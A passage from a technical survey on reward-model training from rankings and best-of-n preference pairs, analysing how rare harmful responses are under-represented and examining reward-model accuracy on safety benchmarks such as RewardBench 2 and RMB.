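- Worst first: the inverse weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The annotator strikes out 2 with probability 0.5/1.75, or 0.286, and then strikes out 1 rather than 4 with probability 1/1.25, or 0.8. The product is 0.229.

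Choosing different weights for the second model wouldn't remove the discrepancy. Ragain and Ugander credit the psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959) with the proposition that the two models give the same probabilities for rankings of three or more items only when every order is equally likely. With two items they always agree, since picking the better one and rejecting the worse one are the same act. A developer can therefore apply either model to a preference pair, but must assume how the annotator produced a longer list.

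How much a ranking reveals about its lowest items depends on whether annotators are assumed to pick the best or the worst item first. In the worst-first model, the annotator picks the toxic recipe as worst with probability 0.93. That choice adds 0.065 units of information about the recipe's score but only 0.006 about the excellent response's. For the recipe, this one "worst" label provides about as much information as a full best-first ranking in its most likely order. The amount is still far below the maximum of 0.25 because the choice is so easy.

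Nobody in these studies tested which model describes people who rank chatbot responses, but there is some evidence about sushi. Ragain and Ugander fitted both kinds of model to a well-known collection of complete rankings of ten sushi types. To their surprise, the worst-first models fitted slightly better. The last few places were also a little easier to predict when working up from the bottom than the first few were when working down from the top. (The published description of the dataset originally had the order the wrong way round, so some earlier researchers had fitted their models backwards.)

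They also tried more flexible models, in which the other available options can affect the choice between two items. On Nascar race results, these models did about as well as Plackett-Luce for the leading places, but one was clearly better for the lower finishers, particularly the last ten. Car races are very different from judgments of advice about mould, but a developer who checks only how well a reward model predicts winners could still miss a poor fit lower down.

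### Losses that weight the top on purpose

Some training methods are designed to give the top of a ranking more influence. The idea comes from search engines, where a mistake in the first result matters more than one in the fiftieth. A common measure of search quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), divides the value of each result by a number that grows with its position, then adds up these discounted values. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides that total by the highest total possible.

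Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, adapted this approach to language models. Their preferred method, LiPO-λ, trains a language model directly on ranked lists, much as DPO does on pairs. Each response has a label ψ between 0 and 1 for its quality and an implicit score, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The loss adds up the Bradley-Terry losses on all pairs, each multiplied by a weight:

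weight(i, j) = |G(i) − G(j)| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|

Here G(i) = 2^ψ(i) − 1 is the gain, and D(i) = log(1 + rank of i) is the rank discount. The rank comes from the model's current implicit scores, so the weights change during training.

Take a list of eight responses that the model already has in the right order. The top two have labels of 0.9 and 0.8, and the bottom two have labels of 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

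| Pair | Gain difference | Discount difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.532 | 0.067 |
| Ranks 7 and 8 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

Both pairs differ by 0.1 in quality, but the top pair has about 34 times the weight. The rank discount accounts for most of this, a factor of 21.

The loss still takes bad responses into account. The pair at ranks 1 and 8 has a weight of 0.78, the largest in the list. If the model wrongly ranked the worst response first and the best one second, that pair would have a weight of 0.42, more than 200 times that of the bottom pair. LiPO-λ therefore gives a lot of weight to moving a bad response down from the top and very little to the order of responses near the bottom. This weighting is sensible for a chatbot that gives one answer, but it would be less sensible for training a reward model that later has to tell a bad answer from a catastrophic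 one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with eight responses per prompt, labelled by a separate reward model. An AI judge preferred LiPO-λ's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference answers 68.3% of the time, against 67.1% for DPO on all pairs, a difference within the margin of error. On dialogue, the win rates were 47.9% and 44.8%. The difference on summaries was clearer when human raters picked the best of three. They chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and those of a version trained with the Plackett-Luce loss 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. Replacing either the gain or the discount difference with a constant made the results worse. The dialogue data came only from the helpfulness part of Bai and colleagues' collection, and none of the evaluations measured harmfulness.

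In these experiments, the Plackett-Luce loss did no better with the AI judge than the pairwise loss, although Zhu and colleagues proved it more efficient. Their proof assumes that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, and there is no particular reason to expect this of rankings derived from a reward model.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, train a language model on a smooth approximation of NDCG. If NDCG is calculated for only the top k places, the order of the responses below them has no effect. Zhao and colleagues normally used the whole list of eight. When they counted only the top four places, the trained model's win rate against its starting point, as judged by a reward model, fell from 64.3% to 61.9%. This suggests that the lower half of a ranking can contain useful information even for ordinary quality, though the model had only half a billion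 parameters.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method's win rate averaged 80.9% across four evaluations, compared with 80.7% for a LiPO-style weighting. The training lists always included the two lowest-scoring of the nine responses available for each prompt. But the evaluations covered general conversation and instructions, and the researchers left the problem of harmful responses to future work on building the data.

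The discount needn't be so steep. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, trained models in five languages on lists of four responses, made up of a good and a bad answer in both English and the target language. Their main weighting scheme, nDCG2, replaces the two ranks in the discount with the distance between them:

discount difference = |1/D(distance) − 1/D(distance + 1)|, where D(x) = log(1 + x)

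Neighbours at the bottom of a list then have the same discount difference as neighbours at the top, 0.532. In the eight-response example, the top pair's advantage would fall from a factor of 34 to 1.6, and the gain would account for all of the remaining advantage. In Korean, the trained Llama-3-8B beat its starting point in 68.5% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 65.0% for DPO. Several weighting schemes improved results, including the steeper one in LiPO-λ, so strong emphasis on the top doesn't seem necessary for improvement, at least with lists of four. The tests covered conversation, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and didn't include harmful responses either.

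## What does a reward model learn from best-of-n pairs?

Many developers build preference pairs without collecting a ranking. They sample n responses to a prompt, use the best as the chosen response, and use one of the others as the rejected response. In best-vs-random, they draw the rejected response at random from the remaining n − 1, while in best-vs-worst they use the one the judge rates worst. With n = 2, the methods are identical because only one other response is left.

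UltraFeedback is a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) followed an existing convention to turn these ratings into pairs. They took the top-rated response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, which leaves out two of the four responses, often including the worst. For the data they generated themselves, they paired the best response with the worst.

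### How often a pair contains a harmful response

Suppose 1% of a base policy's answers are harmful, and the judge always ranks harmful answers last. Eight samples contain 0.08 harmful answers on average. Best-vs-random picks the rejected response at random from the seven losers, so it is harmful in about 0.08/7, or 1.1%, of pairs. Best-vs-worst picks a harmful answer whenever there is one, which happens in 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, of pairs.

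If only one answer in 10,000 is harmful, both figures become tiny. To build 10,000 pairs with n = 8, a developer has to sample 80,000 answers, of which about eight are harmful. About eight of the 10,000 pairs will contain a harmful answer with best-vs-worst, and about one will with best-vs-random.

If the developer split the same 80,000 answers into 40,000 ordinary pairs, those pairs would also include all eight harmful answers, so best-vs-worst doesn't find more of them. The developer would have to label more pairs, but each harmful answer would be compared with a typical answer instead of the best of eight, so saturation would be a little less severe.

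The worst of n samples is also much better than the worst response a model can give. Half of the time, the worst of eight samples is above the 8th percentile of the model's answers, and the worst of 64 is above the 1st. A one-in-10,000 answer appears in only 0.6% of sets of 64. How bad the worst sample is also depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality, sampled several Llama-3-8B responses to each, and scored the responses with a reward model. Clear, complete prompts raised the score of the worst sample as well as the best.

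In best-vs-worst pairs, the rejected response is the one the judge ranks lowest. Suppose the judge ranks the bleach-and-ammonia recipe fourth out of eight because it is well written. Best-vs-worst pairing will always discard it, while best-vs-random pairing will use it as the rejected response one time in seven. A bad response that the judge moderately overrates can therefore disappear from best-vs-worst data altogether.

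### An early test of best-vs-worst

Pace and colleagues say they were the first to show that best-of-n sampling could improve reward model training. They began with a preference model trained on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from a language model. The preference model compared these two at a time, then compared winners with winners and losers with losers until one of each was left. These two responses formed a new pair. They trained the final reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and new pairs.

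The table gives their results on summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often a separately trained judge preferred the reward model's top-scoring summary out of 64 over a single ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Accuracy on high-confidence comparisons | Win rate of the selected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
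| Plus new pairs with n = 2 | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-vs-worst pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Best-vs-worst pairs helped on all the datasets tested, including Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons. They helped about as much as adding the same number of human comparisons. The gains were smaller where the first preference model was less accurate.

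Pace and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to cleaner labels. Their judge was a model that agreed with people on only about 70% of pairs. When the judge compared two random responses, it often got the order wrong, and the new reward model learned its mistakes. The best and worst of 64 responses usually differ so much in quality that even a mediocre judge can order them. The new responses also came from the language model that the reward model would later score, while most responses in the human data did not. Both explanations could hold even if the reward model learned nothing about dangerous responses.

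The labels provably become reliable as n grows. If the judge's preference probabilities are within ε of the truth on every pair, then the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε in the limit. A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses but badly wrong about a rare harmful one doesn't satisfy this assumption, and a larger n makes it more likely that the judge will have to evaluate such a response.

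In one experiment, dropping the pairs whose responses the language model was least likely to produce improved the summaries that the reward model selected, but this kind of filter would tend to remove rare failures as well.

### The scores that training aims for

The choice of n would affect a reward model even if the judge never made a mistake, so cleaner labels can't fully explain its effect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what scores a reward model would learn from unlimited data if the judge always identified the best response.

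They start with a simplified version of best-vs-random in which the rejected response is a fresh sample, independent of the n candidates. Let p(y) be the probability that the base policy produces response y. Let F(y), the quantile of y, be the probability that a random response is no better than y. For y to be the best of n, all n samples must be no better than y, and at least one must be y itself:

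P(best is y) = F(y)^n − (F(y) − p(y))^n

Now take the pairs in the data that consist of y and some other response y′. The frequency with which y is the chosen one is proportional to P(best is y) × p(y′), and the frequency with which y′ is chosen is proportional to P(best is y′) × p(y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of these two, so the ideal score is

r(y) = log(P(best is y) / p(y)) + a constant

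A response thus scores highly if it appears much more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The formula works because the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Pukdee and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that Bradley-Terry fits a dataset's preferences exactly whenever the two draws are independent.

The ideal scores always put responses in the right order, but the distances between them can be very different from the true ones. Suppose the base policy gives the excellent answer to the mould question 10% of the time, the good one 40%, the mediocre one 49% and the harmful one 1%. The formula then gives these gaps:

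| Gap between | True scores | Ideal scores, n = 2 | Ideal scores, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Good and mediocre | 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Mediocre and harmful | 3 | 3.9 | 27.4 |

The true scores affect the last two columns only through their order. If the harmful answer were twice as bad, its ideal score would be the same. If it were equally bad but appeared once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 100, the gap for n = 8 would grow from about 27 to about 60. The ideal score therefore measures how rarely an answer is this bad. A harmless but useless answer that was just as rare and ranked last would get the same score as the toxic recipe.

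A larger n also makes the scores imply stronger preferences than people have. A gap of 4.9 implies that 99% of people would prefer the good answer to the mediocre one, but under the true scores only 73% would. The scores are poorly calibrated even though they rank the answers perfectly. Some of the exaggeration comes from assuming a perfect judge, since real annotators would make mistakes, which would pull the scores closer together.

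In actual best-vs-random and best-vs-worst, both responses come from the same set, so the chosen one is always better than the rejected one. A reward model can therefore always reduce its loss by widening the margins, and no finite scores minimize the loss. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the size of the scores is limited, the fitted margins approach the ideal ones as n grows. The average squared difference between them is at most a constant divided by n − 1 for best-vs-random, and it shrinks exponentially for best-vs-worst. But this is an average over the training pairs, so if one pair in 10,000 contains a harmful response, the margins on those pairs could be far from ideal and barely change the average.

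The earlier paper simulates preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry. It disturbs a set of preferences so that no assignment of scores can reproduce them, while leaving the best available scores unchanged. With more data, the reward model approached those scores just as it had without the disturbance. But after 131,072 pairs, its preference probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the undisturbed preferences. More data of the same kind can't remove this sort of calibration error.

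### A large gap that the data cannot measure

For two responses y and y′, the ideal margin is approximately

n × log(F(y) / F(y′))

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. When there are very many possible responses, each with a tiny probability, the multiplier becomes n − 1. The corresponding ideal for best-vs-worst, again with independent draws, replaces F with F/(1 − F). The next table applies these formulas with n = 8. The figures are calculations, and nobody measured them in a trained reward model.

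| Percentiles compared | Ideal margin, random rejected response | Ideal margin, worst-of-8 rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1th and 1st | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| 1st and 50th | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| 50th and 99th | 4.8 | 32.2 |
| 99th and 99.9th | 0.06 | 16.2 |

When the rejected response is picked at random, the ideal scale spreads bad responses further apart than good ones, even though the data is top-heavy. It separates two terrible responses by 16 points, but a middling response from an outstanding one by only 5.

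The reason is that bad responses rarely win. For a response at the 1st percentile to be the best of eight, the other seven must all be at or below the 1st percentile, which has a probability of 0.01^7, or one in 10^14. For a response at the 0.1th percentile, the probability is one in 10^21. The second probability is ten million times smaller, and the natural logarithm of ten million is 16.1.

No real dataset is large enough to reveal this difference, because the best of eight responses comes from the bottom 1% only about once in 10^16 pairs. Both responses therefore appear only as rejected responses, nearly always paired with a far better one. The 5-point gap higher up is much easier to estimate, because the best of eight comes from the bottom half about once in 256 pairs.

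Training wouldn't produce the larger gap anyway, because a pair's influence on the scores is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.7% at a margin of 5 to about one in nine million at a margin of 16. A bad response's final score would therefore depend on how long training lasts, how strongly the developer penalises extreme scores, and how similar the response's text is to other text in the data.

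Best-vs-worst pairing has the same difficulty at both ends. Its ideal scores for the 99th and 99.9th percentiles differ by 16 points, but responses that good are almost never the worst of eight, so the data cannot measure this gap either.

### Connectivity and the shrinking comparison graph

These examples concern pairs of responses that never meet. Connectivity describes the problem for a whole dataset. Take any two scoring rules that the reward model could represent, and compute how much their margins differ:

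average squared difference on the training pairs / average squared difference on the test pairs

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such rules. For a list of items with separate scores, it matches a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is.

Suppose two rules give the same scores, except that one scores every harmful response 5 points lower. Their margins differ only on pairs that contain exactly one harmful response. Suppose also that a fraction p of the base policy's responses are harmful, and that every test pair sets a harmful response against an acceptable one. The bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the independent version of best-vs-random then limits connectivity to roughly p, whatever the value of n. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, that limit is about 0.0001. The same calculation for best-vs-worst gives about n × p, or 0.0008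 with n = 8.

The bound on the reward model's squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so rare harmful responses can make the bound 10,000 times looser. The bound covers the worst case, and a reward model that generalises well from other text may have a much smaller error.

As n grows, the comparisons also cover fewer kinds of pairs. In the limit, every best-vs-random pair compares the best possible response with one of the others, and every best-vs-worst pair compares the best possible response with the worst.

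The effect is already strong at n = 8. Suppose the base policy gives each of the four mould answers a quarter of the time, and the developer discards pairs of identical answers. The share of each kind of pair is then:

| Pair | n = 2 | n = 8, best-vs-random | n = 8, best-vs-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 16.7% | 30.3% | 0.4% |
| Excellent and mediocre | 16.7% | 30.3% | 9.2% |
| Excellent and harmful | 16.7% | 30.3% | 80.4% |
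| Good and mediocre | 16.7% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Good and harmful | 16.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Mediocre and harmful | 16.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Best-vs-worst pairing increases the share of pairs containing the harmful answer from 50% to 90%, but most of those pairs are uninformative. Comparisons with the mediocre answer, which are the most informative about the harmful answer's score, fall from one in six of all pairs to one in 250.

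### Choosing n

A larger n widens the ideal margins, so a reward model can make larger errors and still get the order right. But it also lowers connectivity, which makes larger errors possible.

The earlier paper's experiments support both parts. In one, the researchers kept the order of 16 responses but spaced their true scores evenly, so that no two were very close. Reward models trained on these scores were more accurate, especially with little data, and most of the gain came from pairs that had previously been close. Among the public datasets they compared, SHP had the highest connectivity to the test but gave only 78.4% accuracy. UltraFeedback, which had lower connectivity and larger margins, gave 82.2%.

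For best-of-n data, Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee subtracts an error term proportional to

C / (n² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of pairs grows. When pairs are few, C is large and the n² is valuable. When pairs are plentiful, C is already small and there is less to gain from a larger n. They therefore recommend a large n when labels are scarce, and a small n with more pairs when labels are cheap.

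The formula is useless as a numerical guarantee for rare harmful responses, because C contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest margin the reward model must represent. In the mould example with n = 8, the largest ideal margin is about 34, so the factor is close to 600 trillion. The advice about n therefore needs support from experiments.

The first test used synthetic data with 16 equally likely responses and the independent version of best-vs-random. With few training pairs, a larger n gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, n = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger n, and at 131,072 pairs it beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Accuracy was measured equally over all pairs of responses, including the pairs of poor responses that a large n leaves out of the training data.

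The next experiment used real prompts from UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored them. The new reward model was a single trained layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama. A larger n again helped when pairs were few, and best-vs-worst was better than best-vs-random. With many pairs, the differences mostly disappeared, but a smaller n never overtook a larger one. Three other base models showed the same broad pattern.

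Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less here because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible responses. If they are right, an ordinary benchmark can fail to detect what is lost when n is large, since it contains few comparisons between two poor responses. Alternatively, the loss may be small in practice because a language model applies what it learns about one response to similar ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Skywork-Reward-V2 labeled both the training and test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, including any mistakes it makes about bad responses.

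The recommendation also depends on what counts as a label. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2, but needed twice as many generated responses. Finding the best of n responses in a tournament takes n − 1 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues give the figure as about log₂ n, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with n = 2. A large n saves labelling effort only if the annotator can quickly spot the best response in a list. Pukdee and colleagues give images as an example, but long technical answers would be much harder.

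### Changing which responses are in the pool

Developers can also change the base policy, for instance by sampling from a different model or filtering responses before choosing the best. Pukdee and colleagues propose a rule for this based on "between mass", the share of the pool that lies between two responses in quality. The ideal margin widens as between mass increases. For safety, they recommend a pool with many mediocre responses, flawed but not obviously dangerous, to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

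The researchers tested the idea on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. For each prompt, they chose a band containing 30% of responses by score, such as the bottom 30% or the top 30%. They accepted every sampled response inside the band and accepted those outside it with 20% probability. For the bottom band, this raised its share of the pool from 30% to about 68%. They also ran the reverse, making responses in the band rarer. From each new pool, they built 512 best-vs-random pairs with n = 4 and trained a reward model. They repeated the whole procedure with 10 random seeds.

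Adding responses from the bottom band improved test accuracy the most. Adding responses from the top band or removing responses from the bottom band reduced it substantially. Of the experiments here, this one gives the most direct evidence that a pool of mostly good responses makes a reward model worse at safety comparisons.

This evidence is about moderately bad responses. The bottom 30% of a model's answers is a very different group from the worst one in 10,000, and hardly any of the 512 pairs would contain an answer that rare. The bands are also based on a reward model's scores, so the lowest-scoring responses may not be the worst ones. If the test pairs resemble the published dataset, where an AI judge labelled most of the chosen responses unsafe, many of them compare two bad answers. Low-scoring training responses could then help simply because they resemble the test responses.

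Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on the two other tasks tested, grade-school maths and general instructions. In maths, the useful comparisons were between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones, and a pool full of top-scoring answers contained fewer of these wrong solutions. The theory assumes a perfect judge, but Skywork's scores for correct and incorrect maths solutions overlapped so much that the researchers kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher.

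When harmful answers are very rare, widening the ideal margin achieves little, because it is already too large for any dataset to measure. In the mould example, where 1% of answers are harmful and 49% are mediocre, the ideal margin between mediocre and harmful answers with n = 8 is 27.4. Raising the mediocre share to 79% would increase it only to 30.7.

The extra mediocre answers would also help by pairing the harmful answer more often with a response closer to it in quality. When a best-vs-random pair with n = 4 contains the harmful answer, the chosen response is the best of the other three samples. That response is mediocre about 12% of the time in the original pool and about 51% of the time in the pool with more mediocre answers. The harmful answer would appear no more often, but its comparisons would be much more informative.

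An experiment in the earlier paper fits this reading. Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true scores by different factors, and each time chose the distribution of rejected responses that gave the highest connectivity. Accuracy improved only when the true margins were large, because responses with small margins were too close in score for better coverage to help. Harmful responses typically have large margins, so a better choice of comparisons should matter for them.

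A developer can also create rejected responses deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, some of which combine a good response from a weaker language model with a bad one from a stronger model. Some of these bad responses were produced by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. They are fluent and detailed but answer the wrong question, so they are harder for the reward model to reject than obviously poor answers. Pairs like these avoid saturation, but an off-topic answer is a much milder failure than a dangerous one.

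## Are reward models less accurate on bad responses than on good ones?

A reward model's accuracy on bad responses depends on the task. Separating a harmful response from an acceptable one, such as the bleach-and-ammonia recipe from vague advice to scrub, should be fairly easy because the two are far apart in quality. Ordering two harmful responses by severity is harder, especially if most of the training comparisons set harmful responses against good ones. Calibration also requires margins that match how often people would choose each response. A reward model can do well at any one of these tasks and badly at the others.

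### One-word answers to harmless questions

The most direct comparison of good and bad responses used questions unrelated to safety. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied ten open reward models. Nine came from the top twenty on the leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark, and the tenth was the best reward model with 2 billion parameters. Each model scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies, which included emoji and bits of code, had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

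All ten reward models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones. This is reasonable, since nearly every token in a vocabulary is a useless answer to the question. But the lowest-scoring tokens differed between models. In one model they were slurs and words for violence, while in another from the same developer they were mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern comes from training for harmlessness and the second from training for helpfulness.

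They then compared the scores with two published lists of positive and negative words. Scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and in nine when the question asked for the "best" thing ever. Most of the reward models therefore distinguished good from very good words more sharply than bad from very bad ones.

When the question asked for the "worst" thing ever, the pattern reversed, with negative words having the steeper slope on average. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal, so it is weaker than the original effect. A negative word is a good answer to that question, so both results fit the idea that reward models distinguish more finely among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones.

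To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. It had 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings average 0.

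| Items | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All 7,530 | 0.29 | 64.5% |
| The 100 that people ranked highest | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| The 100 that people ranked lowest | 0.08 | 54% |

The reward models agreed with people on the lowest-ranked items barely more often than chance. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher. The last column can be calculated from tau if there are no ties.

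The gap between 0.19 and 0.08 is weak evidence at best. For two unrelated rankings of 100 items, chance alone gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.07. Using ten reward models helps less than ten independent ones would, because they all scored the same items and tended to agree with one another. The human ranking also rests on uneven data, with some items appearing in thousands of comparisons and others in only six. If people saw less difference among the lowest items than among the highest, agreement would be lower at the bottom even if the reward models were equally good at both ends.

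Some of the largest disagreements between people and the reward models were about acceptable things that the models scored very low. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd and "Human sexual activity" 45th, but the models ranked them 6,591st and 5,913th on average. In a search using one of the models, "Jews" was also among the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is harmlessness training, because identity groups appear disproportionately often in rejected examples. If a topic appears mostly in rejected responses, training can push down the score of the topic itself. The lowest-scoring responses then include some that aren't among the worst. This can't explain every disagreement, though, since the models also ranked "Electronics" thousands of places lower than people did.

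Christian and colleagues conjecture that asking annotators which response is better, as is usual, makes reward models less sensitive to bad responses. They cite psychology experiments in which people paid more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when cancelling one. With only two responses, asking which is worse should produce the same label as asking which is better, unless the wording changes what annotators decide. None of the researchers cited here tested this by training one reward model on each wording. Bai and colleagues did have workers pick the more harmful reply when collecting red-team data, which shows that asking for the worse response is at least practical.

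These results fit the top-heavy explanation but don't test it, because Christian and colleagues compared finished reward models without varying the training data. Something else could have caused the asymmetry. For instance, common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which suggests that biases from the underlying language model carry over into the scores. One-word answers also leave out most of what makes a response harmful. A single word can be an offensive slur, but dangerous instructions, such as a recipe for toxic gas, take whole sentences.

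### Accuracy also falls at the top

Other evidence suggests that reward models are less accurate on good responses. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the base stage, 70% from the rejection-sampling stage and 67% from the online stage. The responses improved at each stage, so accuracy fell as quality rose. The researchers also found that, among pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. This second result is about high-scoring responses, not necessarily good ones, because the reward model itself assigned the scores.

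Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons. Telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, the training data contained few very good responses, and two responses from the top of the scale usually have similar scores. Only the lack of data would be a fault in how they collected preferences. It is also the reverse of the top-heavy problem, since here the good responses are scarce.

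The similarity of the scores could by itself cause a large drop in accuracy, even for a perfect reward model. Suppose true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model reproduces them exactly. Annotators are noisy, so under the Bradley-Terry model this reward model would agree with them on about 72% of random pairs. If both responses come from the best tenth, the average gap between their scores shrinks from 1.1 to 0.4, and agreement falls to about 60%. Agreement would be the same in the worst tenth, because a bell curve is symmetrical.

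*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) measured the same effect in reward models for speech quality. Even the best type of model was wrong at least 40% of the time on pairs of recordings with the closest average human ratings, and errors became much rarer as the difference in ratings grew. Comparing accuracy on a strong language model's responses with accuracy on a weak one's has the same problem. For rewards based on written criteria, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports accuracy of 40–49% on pairs from a stronger model and 66–70% on pairs from a weaker one.

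So neither Bai and colleagues' figures nor the two values of tau can show whether reward models are less accurate at the bad end of the scale or the good end. A fair comparison would need pairs with equal gaps at both ends.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Most safety benchmarks test whether a reward model can separate a harmful response from an acceptable one. RewardBench checks whether the reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by offering four responses to each prompt, so that guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. In each of its 450 safety items, one response rightly declines to comply and the other three comply. The reward model must score the refusal above all three.

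The 21 top reward models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88% and 97% on safety. The overall leader, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, scored 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factual accuracy, 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on following precise instructions. For openly harmful requests, these results count against the claim that reward models are unreliable on bad responses.

However, a refusal is easy to recognise. Bai and colleagues note that to score well on red-team prompts, a model probably needs to learn little more than to classify harmful requests and reply with something like "I can't answer that." That wouldn't help with the mould question, which is harmless itself and dangerous only in its answer. The same 21 models scored between 67% and 87% on RewardBench 2's factuality section, which is closer to this problem because some of its wrong answers come from models told to make subtle factual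 errors. Few of those errors would hurt anyone, so the scores are still indirect evidence about dangerous advice.

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to include more than choices between a refusal and a harmful response. They collected responses from 14 language models, including responses to 1,021 red-team prompts, and had GPT-4 score each for harmlessness on a five-point scale. They paired responses to the same prompt whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points. Some pairs contain two harmless responses, one better than the other. Others may well contain two harmful ones, since scores of 2 and 1 would qualify.

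This test was much harder. Of the 19 models tested, which included both reward models and chat models used as judges, 17 were less accurate on harmlessness pairs than on helpfulness pairs. The median difference was 7 percentage points. The two benchmarks have at least two reward models in common:

| Reward model | RMB, helpfulness pairs | RMB, harmlessness pairs | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
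| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 72.1% | 94.2% |

Noisy labels explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's order on only 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs they checked, compared with 89.1% for the original RewardBench. But they agreed on fewer helpfulness pairs, 75.4%, so worse labels don't obviously explain why harmlessness was harder within RMB. The responses in the harmlessness pairs may have been closer in quality. Zhou and colleagues balanced the score differences, but one point on a harmlessness scale needn't equal one point on a helpfulness scale. Their main results also combine all the harmlessness pairs, so we can't tell from them how accurate reward models are when both responses are harmful.

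Reward models that score well on these tests may do worse when the tests are changed slightly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on perturbed versions of the safety sections of RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and superficial polish. Nearly all the models showed substantial weaknesses, and more on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that benchmark scores can be misleading when the benchmark's responses differ from those of the language model being trained. A rare harmful response from that model may look nothing like the benchmark's examples.

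Researchers still rely on these tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2, again with one correct response and three wrong ones per item, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses RewardBench and RM-Bench. Even perfect accuracy on RewardBench 2 would not show whether a reward model can tell which wrong responses are worse, because the benchmark doesn't rank the three by severity. A reward model could rank the most dangerous response second, just below the correct one, and still get a perfect score.

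Another widely quoted criticism comes from *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which calls five leading reward models unreliable on safety, but the responses those models scored were harmless. The researchers reformatted the answers in ordinary training datasets, and language models trained on the reformatted answers were usually more resistant to attack. For example, Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers under attack fell from 57% to 32% with one reformatted dataset. Yet the reward models often gave the reformatted answers lower scores. This shows that a reward model may not predict how training data affects safety, which is much harder to judge than whether an answer is harmful.

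### Ordering harmful responses by severity

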